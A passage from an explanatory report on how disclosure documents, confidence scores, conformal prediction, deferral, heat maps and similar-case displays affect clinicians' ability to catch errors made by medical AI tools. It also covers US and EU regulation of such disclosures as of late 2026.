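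Subgroup performance figures can help users tell the tool's errors from its correct outputs (a higher d′, in signal detection terms) across all patients, because the figures differ between groups with different error rates. They don't change d′ among patients with dark skin, who all share the same figure. To improve d′ within that group, users need information from the individual case or knowledge of what the tool's failures look like, which hospitals can teach.

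### What user studies have measured

Anik and Bunt's *Data-Centric Explanations* (2021) introduced the idea of describing training data to users. According to *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), these explanations cover how much data the developers collected, where it came from, who collected it and how they labelled it. They also give the distribution of gender, race, age and country, the recommended uses and potential problems. Anik and Bunt showed the explanations to people in four imagined situations and concluded that the explanations could affect users' trust in a system and help them judge its fairness. They studied people's opinions about systems and did not measure whether anyone rejected wrong medical advice.

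The closest medical work is on a dashboard that predicts a person's risk of developing diabetes. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya et al., 2023) compared data-centric explanations, which set a patient's results against an overview of the data, with feature importance and with examples. Eleven health professionals took part in interviews, followed by 45 health professionals and 51 patients in a larger study. Participants preferred the data-centric explanations. The study measured how understandable, useful, actionable and trustworthy people found each type.

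This version improves on a general description of the dataset because it changes from patient to patient. A nurse might notice that her patient's blood sugar is far outside the range common in the training data. But the prediction for an unusual patient can still be correct, and the measured preference does not show that the display helps nurses find incorrect predictions.

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya et al., 2024) later gave health professionals a more active role by having them change a prediction model's training data to improve the model. Explanations of the model alone did not guide them well enough, but data-centric explanations helped them understand the effects of their changes. This suggests that clinicians can use facts about data to find faults in a dataset, which is closer to a purchasing committee's task than to that of a doctor judging one output for one patient.

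Few studies have tested whether users' trust in AI affects how well they catch its errors. In their review of 45 studies, Jackson and colleagues found 11 that measured users' attitudes to AI before the task, and none that tested whether these attitudes affected performance. Users with negative attitudes were less likely to agree with AI recommendations, which could mean they caught more errors, rejected more good advice, or both. There also seem to be few experiments in which researchers give clinicians facts about training data and then count how much wrong advice they accept.

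*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* provides some evidence about disclosing performance. In its experiment, participants classified samples of dark and light cells with AI recommendations. One group read beforehand that the AI was 20% wrong, another that it was 80% correct, and a third received no figure. The wrong recommendations were for samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

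| Information about the AI | Wrong advice followed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 87% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 80% |
| None | 29% | 71% |

The first two groups were given the same fact, but the group that read about errors followed wrong advice less often. The groups ranked in the same order in a second phase of the experiment, with error rates of 7%, 13% and 19% on these samples. The warning also seems to have caused few extra mistakes when the advice was correct. On samples with 60% dark and 40% light cells, which are just as mixed but came with correct advice, participants made mistakes 7%, 6% and 5% of the time, and the groups did not differ reliably. Treating those mistakes as false rejections gives a d′ of about 2.6 with the "20% wrong" warning and 2.2 with no information.

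The warning was the same for every sample, so it could not have shown which advice was wrong. It probably helped by making people look at the cells, where they could see the answer. A similar warning should therefore help with medical errors that a clinician can see once she checks, such as a nipple shadow marked as a nodule. It is much less likely to help with a subtle cancer or a risk score that nobody can verify by looking. The wrong advice also always came on the same kind of sample, which made the pattern easier to learn than in most real failures.

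Saying nothing about testing may also influence whether users follow an AI's advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an experiment on whether physicians learn from evidence that contradicts an AI, did not tell participants whether the system was validated or experimental. The paper suggests that participants probably assumed it was validated and free of errors, and may have followed it for that reason. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it fits the cell experiment, where the group given no information followed wrong advice most often.

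### Labels, cards and datasheets

Researchers have proposed several standard disclosure documents for different readers. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) proposed one for clinical staff, the model facts label, in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*. It resembles the leaflet that comes with a medicine but fits on one page. Their example, for a sepsis model at Duke University's hospital, covers what the model does, how it works, how it performed in tests, how to use it and when not to. It warns staff not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because the developers neither trained nor tested it there. A nurse can follow this warning without knowing any statistics, because she only needs to know which ward she is in.

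Model cards have a wider technical audience. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and ask developers to state a model's intended uses, training and evaluation data, performance and limits. Developers should report performance for separate groups and their combinations, because a model that works on average for women and for older people may still fail older women.

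A datasheet describes a dataset before anyone has built a model from it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) lists questions for dataset creators about why they collected the data, what it contains, how they gathered and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. The same datasheet can serve every developer who later uses the data.

STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, adapted this approach to medicine. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) set out its 29 recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. Eighteen cover how to document datasets, including which groups are present, which are missing and why, and where the labels or measurements may be biased. The other 11 are for users of the data, who should identify groups at risk of harm, test performance in those groups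 and report what they find.

These documents depend on one another. If the dataset's creators never recorded ethnicity, the model's developer cannot report performance by ethnic group, and the hospital cannot put it on a facts label. The most useful entry is then "not recorded", because a blank looks much like an absence of problems.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The United States briefly had a broad disclosure requirement but has now withdrawn it. From January 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software, required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.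 The facts included the tool's funding source, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its use of demographic data, and descriptions of the training and test data (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024).

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing all of these "model card" requirements. It adopted that change in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the duties to support source attributes, let users see and modify them, and manage the risks of predictive tools end on 28 December 2026. After public comment, ONC abandoned many of its other proposed cuts and removed 14 certification criteria instead of 34.

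ONC argued mainly that clinicians did not use the information. The proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The user studies partly support this, since none shows that facts about training data help clinicians reject wrong advice. But ONC's evidence on use came from developers, who bore the cost of the requirement and, according to National Law Review, reported that most clinical users did not engage with the attributes. The old rule also let developers put the information behind a link, so its placement may explain the low use as much as its value does.

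TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, and that the American Hospital Association asked it to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged. The California Attorney General (2026), also an opponent, compared the requirements to a nutrition label. Nonalgorithmic recounts that some commenters objected that the real readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. This objection is strong because these teams can reject a badly tested tool before it produces any wrong output, and a measure of bedside use would miss that benefit.

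The US health department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, not just the model-card changes (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Hospitals should not expect lower prices, because ONC assumes that developers will invest the savings in new technology (Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). Developers may still publish the attributes voluntarily, and hospitals can demand them by contract. ONC may also return to AI oversight in its next rule, but it has not committed to new transparency requirements (Legal 500, *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched*, 2026).

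The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device, which includes software that reads medical images. In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA recommended that labelling describe the model's inputs and outputs, its development and test data, its performance and its known limitations. The draft included a model card as one way to present this information. Unlike a regulation, FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

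Many tools inside health records are not legally medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from FDA device regulation if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, a requirement close to verifiability. Nonalgorithmic argues that, for many of these tools, ending the source attributes leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal safeguard.

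The text of the European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and the circumstances that may affect its performance. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include performance for specific groups and relevant information about the training, validation and test data. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. AI medical devices that need outside certification generally count as high-risk, but the EU has postponed these requirements for such devices until August 2028. The Article 13 instructions are also meant for "deployers", such as hospitals, so a provider may comply without the instructions reaching every clinician.

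### What products publish and who reads it

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the public records of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the records gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% omitted their ages. Fewer than half gave detailed performance results. A dermatologist could not have applied the reasoning about dark skin to most of these devices, because the records lacked the necessary figures.

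European products did little better in *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024). Fehr, Citro and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 certified radiology products against a list of questions about transparency. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The documentation often omitted information about training data and the limits of safe use. Both audits show what a buyer could learn before opening negotiations, but they probably understate what a determined buyer could obtain, because manufacturers may give regulators or customers more than they publish.

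Even complete information may not reach the person who needs it. HIMSS explains that under the old US rule, developers could show source attributes directly, let users drill down to them, or link to another page. A clinician deciding whether to believe an alert has little reason to leave the patient's record and read 31 entries, most of which are irrelevant to that patient.

Having every clinician read the labels is also an inefficient use of clinical time. If 400 clinicians each spent five minutes on the label of each of 12 tools, they would use 400 hours, and they would need to read the labels again after each update. A committee of five could each spend an hour on every label and use only 60 hours. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and request them again with every model update. The committee can then compare the vendor's figures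 with the tool's performance on local patients.

The committee can pass on to users the few facts that depend on the patient. A hospital's software usually holds the patient's age, the ward and the type of scanner, so it can show a short note only when one of the tool's known limits applies, for example "This tool was not tested on portable X-rays." This needs only a simple rule, whereas automatic warnings that a case is unfamiliar need a further calculation by the AI system. The cell experiment suggests that the note should mention errors directly, as in "wrong on one in five portable films", if the hospital has tested enough of these films to know the error rate.

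## Confidence scores and warnings about unfamiliar cases

A confidence score is a system's estimate of the chance that a particular output is right. Unlike most facts about training data, it changes from patient to patient, so it could help a user decide which outputs to doubt.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, 85% of outputs with 85% confidence should be right. Suppose a calibrated system produces 1,000 outputs at three levels of confidence.

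| Confidence | Outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 30 |
| 85% | 300 | 45 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 115 |

If the software flags the 100 least confident of 1,000 outputs, a user who re-examines only those will see 40 of the 115 errors, compared with 11 or 12 in a random 100. The other 75 errors stay unflagged, and 30 of them have the system's highest confidence score, 95%. Those 30 are consistent with perfect calibration, since one in 20 outputs with that score should be wrong.

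A score needs more than calibration to be useful. Overall, 88.5% of these outputs are right, so a system that attached "88.5%" to every output would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the user decide which ones to check.

Many systems are not calibrated. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that the high-confidence predictions of modern neural networks are often wrong, while low-confidence ones can be right. If the scores are too high, a developer can correct them by comparing them with results from patients whose diagnoses are known. Outputs marked 99% that are right 95% of the time are then relabeled 95%. This makes the scores accurate but doesn't change the order of the cases, so the same 100 outputs rank last and the same 75 errors go unflagged.

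### Errors made with high confidence

A system usually computes its confidence from the same features as its answer, so a misleading feature distorts both. If a pneumonia classifier relies on recognising the hospital, as in the earlier example, a healthy patient at the hospital where pneumonia was common may be wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia at "95%" confidence. The scores may look well calibrated in testing because the hospital did predict pneumonia in the developer's data.

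Distribution shift can have the same effect. Logistic regression, one of the simplest prediction models, draws a boundary between sick and healthy patients and becomes more confident the further a patient lies from it:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s)

Here s is proportional to the distance from the boundary. An s of 2 gives 88% confidence and an s of 4 gives 98%. A film from a new scanner may lie far from the boundary merely because it is unlike anything in the training data, and the formula then gives it high confidence. Neural networks usually end with a similar calculation, so they can also give high confidence to unfamiliar cases.

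Clinicians may not notice when a system starts to fail in this way. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with AI advice. They were told in writing that the AI was 96% accurate and saw no confidence scores. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because all the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, 58% was also the catch rate. Only six participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

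A fall to zero is more extreme than most real failures, and the recordings in the last block also had mismatched sound and pictures, which should have made the problem easier to notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest systems should show cues such as uncertainty indicators. An indicator that stayed at 95% throughout the decline would probably have made things worse.

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an AI prediction and an uncertainty score. The experiment deliberately included some confident errors, which were wrong predictions with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, a catch rate of 60%. They then saw an explanation of where the uncertainty came from, which had mixed effects for the confident errors. When it made experts more confident, they said it matched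 their own doubts about the image. The experiment had few experts and no comparison group without scores, so it cannot show whether the scores helped.

### Warnings that a case is unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution detection uses a separate calculation to look for unfamiliar cases. The developer records the distance between each training patient and the most similar other patients, based on the measurements or image features the model uses. The software then calculates the same distance for a new patient and displays a warning if it exceeds 99% of the recorded distances. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* proposes showing the patient's distance beside the smallest, largest and middle range of distances in the training data, so that a clinician can tell whether it is unusually large.

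Suppose that 50 of 1,000 films come from a new scanner, and that the tool misreads 40% of these and 10% of the others. It makes 115 errors, 20 of them on the new scanner's films. A detector that flags 45 of the 50 unfamiliar films, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, gives about 55 warnings, of which about 19 are for films the tool misread. That is a high proportion, and the warnings are especially useful if the tool's confidence scores for those films were 95%, but the detector gives no warning for the other 96 errors.

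Most of those 96 are ordinary mistakes on familiar films. The warnings will also miss errors caused by a shortcut, such as recognising which hospital a film came from, because films from that hospital are very familiar to the classifier. And 36 of the 55 warnings fall on correct outputs, which a user who took "unfamiliar" to mean "wrong" would reject.

A display that distinguished unfamiliar cases from borderline ones would help. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* describes two kinds of uncertainty, vacuity (no evidence for a prediction) and dissonance (conflicting evidence), and suggests that clinicians may find them easier to interpret than the usual technical categories. A confidence score of 60% could reflect either. A radiologist should rely on her own reading if the system's training data included no similar films, but she may want another test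 if the film has features of two diseases.

### Conformal prediction

A system can also express doubt by giving several answers instead of one. Conformal prediction decides how many to give, so that the list contains the right diagnosis at a chosen average rate. To reach 90%, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Take 99 patients with known diagnoses whose records played no part in training.
2. For each patient, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. If the model gave it 70%, the result is 0.30. A high result means that the true diagnosis looked unlikely to the model.
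3. Sort the 99 results and find the 90th smallest. Suppose that it is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

If the model rates a photograph as 70% harmless mole, 20% melanoma and 10% something else, the method lists "mole or melanoma". The method works because a new patient's result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the results of 99 other patients, so it falls in the lowest 90 places 90% of the time. This is true only if new patients are similar to those 99.

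*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that lists must be longer to guarantee that a higher share of them contain the correct diagnosis. In its example, a list at the 95% level contains two diseases, B and D, and the paper says the patient has one of them "with 95% probability". That wording is easy to misread, because the guarantee is an average over many patients, and the chance that this patient has B or D may be much lower.

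A list of possible diagnoses can include the right answer as often as promised on average, yet miss it too often for a dangerous disease. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, built such lists for photographs of seven skin conditions. The lists met the target overall, but they included the right answer more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma. In a second experiment, on slides of tissue that might contain tumours, the guarantee failed at clinics that had supplied no training data. It held again after the researchers recalculated the cut-off with 1,000 images from those clinics. The guarantee can also fail when the mix of diseases changes.

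Another problem is that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use small samples, as *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns. The 90% is an average over all the samples a developer might have drawn. With 19 patients, there is about a one in 12 chance that the lists will contain the right answer less than 80% of the time, compared with a chance below 1% with 99 patients.

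The method is least useful when there are only two possible answers, as in much of screening. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a system could include the correct answer for 90% of patients by giving one correct answer for 80%, both answers for 10% and one wrong answer for 10%. It could also reach 90% by answering "benign or malignant" for 90% of patients and giving one wrong answer for the other 10%.

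Even with a good list, the user must still choose an answer, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to choose is not well defined. A list may also contain answers that no expert would consider. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the lists reliably included the true category of abnormal cervical cells but often added unlikely ones. For lung cancer, *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* advises that a list containing both "will respond" and "will not respond" means only that the tests have not settled whether the patient will respond. The patient may need more tests or closer monitoring, but the list is no reason to change treatment.

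Results from user tests are mixed. In a preregistered randomised trial with three classification tasks, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists. This suggests that the varying length was itself informative.

The closest clinical evidence is less encouraging, although its lists of options were not conformal. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians six difficult cases. Those who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.9% for those who saw two or three options and 47.1% without AI. These differences could be due to chance. Physicians who saw a single poor recommendation often chose a treatment close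 to it, such as a slightly different dose of fluid, and this tended to improve the decision. Those who saw several options chose a listed treatment more often than physicians without AI (38.5% against 15.6%), and the increase was no smaller when the options were poor. One physician complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

### Withholding advice

A system can also defer, withholding its advice and leaving the case to the clinician. Under the rule in *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning*, the system calculates how evenly its probabilities are spread over the possible answers and gives an answer only if the spread is below a set limit. In the example of 1,000 outputs, withholding the 100 least confident would reduce the error rate in the advice users see from 11.5% to 8.3%. It would also save some work, because, as *Just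 how sure are you?* (2026) points out, clinicians have to verify every suggestion a system makes.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for deferral. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the AI's probability for each disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average. Their readings improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Withholding the probabilities in uncertain cases might therefore have kept the benefit and avoided the harm.

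Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm partly to double counting. Suppose that disease and health are equally likely beforehand, and that a radiologist sees a faint shadow that makes disease three times as likely as not (75%). The AI also gives 75%, because of the same shadow. If she treats the two opinions as independent, she multiplies the odds and gets nine to one, or 90%, even though there is no new evidence. The radiologists also gave the AI's probabilities too little weight overall. Given these habits, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, a radiologist with AI would be the best choice for many more cases.

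A system could also withhold advice when its output is unstable. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, examiners sometimes abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI guidance. The AI's assessment was unstable in 45.8% of those cases. The study did not test whether hiding or labelling the unstable output would have prevented the mistakes.

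Developers sometimes use conformal lists to decide when to defer, showing advice only if the list contains a single diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues object that the guarantee does not apply to these single-diagnosis cases taken separately. They recommend directly measuring accuracy among outputs above a confidence limit, though this can require thousands of test images. Users also need to know when the system has withheld its advice. A radiologist who sees an unmarked film may think the AI found nothing, so the software should display a message such as "No AI result for this film".

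### What users do with displayed confidence

Few experiments report results separately for right and wrong advice. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) does so for 192 people without medical jobs, who answered eight difficult medical questions. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI language model, and half of these answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw red shading on individual words, based on the probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote. The researchers asked the model for the whole-answer and step scores, then adjusted the step scores with a published calibration method.

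| Uncertainty shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 18.0% | 0.99 |
| For the whole answer | 43.7% | 23.2% | 0.57 |
| For each step | 49.4% | 18.4% | 0.89 |
| For each word | 41.7% | 11.9% | 0.97 |

No display helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The differences in discrimination (d′) could be due to chance, and they don't suggest a benefit. Shading individual words made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Participants could also follow links and search the web, but those who saw scores for each step did so less often. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no scores, perhaps because the answers seemed to have been checked already. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not choose answers by how good their uncertainty scores were, and they note that language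 models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The results therefore apply more to the scores that language models typically give than to well-calibrated ones.

Even accurate confidence scores may not help if users struggle with the same cases as the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. If 40 of an AI's 100 least confident outputs are wrong, flagging all 100 directs a radiologist to those errors, but she will correct them only if she can read those films better than the AI.

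Clinicians also respond to confidence scores, though it is less clear that they benefit from them. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 clinicians judged breast ultrasound images. When the displayed confidence was below 90%, they trusted the advice less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no score. Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence led to overreliance and lower accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. The estimated loss of accuracy was statistically significant only with high confidence, even though it was much larger with low confidence. The clinicians also saw the conditions in a fixed order, and the results do not separate correct advice from incorrect advice.

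Showing clinicians the AI's uncertainty can also speed up their work. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spine scans. With uncertainty information, they took 38.6 seconds per scan instead of 45.2, and their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. The time saved is worthwhile only if they still catch as many bad outlines, which neither result measures.

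How well users judge their own accuracy may also matter. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) compared radiologists who were about equally accurate without AI. Those whose confidence in their readings better matched their accuracy gained more from AI. This is a correlation, but it makes sense, because a radiologist needs a realistic idea of her own accuracy to properly use an AI's confidence score of 85%.

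### Numbers, words, colours and ranges

Users may not know what a confidence score refers to. If a tool shows "90%" beside "low risk of cancer", the number could be its confidence in that label, but a hurried reader might take it for the risk of cancer. Some scores are not probabilities of being right. The chest X-ray tool described earlier flags any abnormality that scores above 15%, so a reader who takes a score of 20% to mean "probably nothing" may dismiss a finding that the developer considered worth flagging. Calibration also depends on how common the disease is, so a score that is accurate at a specialist clinic can be far too high in general practice.

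A displayed probability can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* suggests this as one reason wrong predictions misled clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs.

When language models state their confidence in words, small differences in wording can change how much people rely on their answers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites other research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy. Hedging can help people catch errors only if the model hedges mainly when it is wrong, which is doubtful for models that interpret medical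 images. *Just how sure are you?* gives examples in which such models described findings that were not in the image and reasoned from them to coherent but wrong answers.

Colour can direct attention to part of an output. Some of Villavicencio's participants used the red words as a guide to what to check. But the shading shows how predictable each word was, not whether the statement is true. A model may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing, and then give a false dose a high probability. On images, colour can mark places where an outline is uncertain. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* produced such maps for organs, which highlighted both the organs' edges and areas that the software had wrongly marked as organ. Nobody has yet validated these maps in clinical practice.

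A range shows how imprecise a risk estimate is, but a wider range doesn't always make the treatment decision less certain. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of statins, which doctors typically consider when the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 10%. A range of 30% to 95% supports treatment throughout, while the narrower range of 5% to 30% leaves the decision uncertain because it includes risks on both sides of the threshold. Marking the threshold on the range would make this easy to see. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* reports that most of these models give no range. It recommends that they do, but cautions that discussing the range with patients is difficult and not always appropriate.

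More detail does not necessarily solve these problems. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that when uncertainty information is too complex, clinicians may ignore it and treat each output as either correct or incorrect. If the warnings are too cautious, clinicians may stop trusting the system.

### How many cases to flag

The designer of a flag has to decide how low the confidence must be to trigger it. The 1,000 outputs allow three choices:

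| Outputs flagged | Number of flags | Errors flagged | Share of flags that are errors | Errors not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% confidence only | 100 | 40 | 40% | 75 |
| 85% or lower | 400 | 85 | 21% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 115 | 11.5% | 0 |

Moving from the first row to the second more than doubles the number of errors flagged but quadruples the number of flags to check, and nearly four in five flags are now false alarms. Suppose a user checks all 100 flags in the first case and finds all 40 errors. In the second case, she would have to check at least 47% of the 400 flags to find as many. If she got tired of false alarms and checked only a third, she would find about 28. A review by Strong and colleagues found that frequent false alarms added to clinicians' review work.

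Flags may also make users less careful with unflagged outputs. Suppose a user catches half of all errors without flags, or about 57. With 100 flags, she catches 80% of the flagged errors, which is 32. She then needs to catch 34% of the unflagged errors to do as well as before. If she assumes unflagged outputs are safe and catches only 30% of the errors in them, the flags have lowered her overall catch rate. A trial should therefore report catch rates for flagged and unflagged errors separately.

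The confidence level that triggers a warning can differ by type of output. A missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary second look, so a hospital could flag "Normal" labels at 85% confidence or lower, but positive findings only at 60% or lower. Radiologists would then spend more of their checking time on films where the AI had marked nothing.

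## Heat maps and similar cases for medical images

A radiologist who sees a confidence score of 60% has a reason to doubt the output, but she doesn't know which part of the film to check. Developers add heat maps and similar cases to help with that. Heat maps are the usual choice. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers that used explanations in AI for skin cancer, and 17 of them explained the output with images. The most common image-based technique was Grad-CAM, a heat map method used in seven papers.

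### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2017) introduced the technique in *Grad-CAM*. It applies to convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through successive layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. The network then combines the feature maps into a score for each possible diagnosis. To explain the score for pneumonia, the software takes five steps:

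1. For each cell of each feature map, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the pneumonia score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients over each feature map. The average is that map's weight, and a negative weight means that the pattern counts against pneumonia.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results together, cell by cell.
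4. It replaces negative totals with zero.
5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours the highest values red.

In the formulas below, Aₖ(i, j) is the value in cell (i, j) of feature map k, y is the pneumonia score and Z is the number of cells in a map. The first sum runs over all cells and the second over all feature maps.

wₖ = (1 ÷ Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

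Suppose that a tiny network has two feature maps of four cells each, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 (weight 0.5) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Feature map 2 (weight −0.5) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | −1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The heat map highlights only the top right cell. The other three look identical, although the network detected evidence against pneumonia in the top left, no evidence in the bottom left and conflicting evidence in the bottom right. A clinician trying to catch an error would probably most want to know about the conflicting evidence.

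The addition in step 3 also hides which patterns produced the heat. A real network can have a thousand feature maps, and a red patch over the right lung may come from detectors that respond to fluid, a scar or a plastic tube. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe this as the main weakness of such maps, which show where the model focused but not what it focused on. The reader learns that something in the patch raised the pneumonia score but has to guess what it was.

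The location a heat map marks is also less exact than it looks. A common type of network reduces an image to a grid of seven by seven cells. On a standard chest film of 35 by 43 cm, each cell covers about 5 by 6 cm, while a lung nodule is by definition no more than 3 cm across. The smooth colours come from the enlargement in step 5. Software often also rescales each map so that its hottest point is always red, which can make weak evidence look as vivid as strong evidence.

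### How similar-case displays work

In the simplest similar-case display, the network converts the new image and every stored image into lists of numbers, and the display shows the stored images whose numbers are closest to the new image's. A dermatologist might see her patient's mole beside five photographs, four of them confirmed by biopsy as melanomas. A heat map doesn't provide confirmed diagnoses like these. But the classifier may not have used those five photographs to reach its answer, and the display doesn't show how they resemble the new one. If the network responds to the rulers that dermatologists place beside suspicious moles, the closest matches may just be other photographs with rulers.

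Prototype models base their predictions on comparisons with training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, which Nicolson and colleagues adapted to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of the head. The model compares patches of the new image with its prototypes, which are patches of training images. For each prototype, it multiplies the similarity of the best match by a learned weight for each age range and adds the result to that range's score. For example, if the best match with a patch from a 30-week scan has a similarity of 3, and the weight for that scan's age range is 0.8, the match adds 2.4 to that range's score. The age range with the highest score is the estimate.

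The original design produced 65 prototypes, too many to show users. After Nicolson and colleagues removed the small weights, the four most important prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%.

This display is more faithful than a search or a heat map because the similarities on the screen are the numbers that produce the answer. The sonographer still has to guess what makes the patches similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that changes people barely notice, such as image compression, can substantially alter the similarity scores. Two patches may therefore match for a reason the sonographer can't see. Some developers add written explanations of what a marked region means, but these create other risks.

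### Whether heat maps reveal a faulty model

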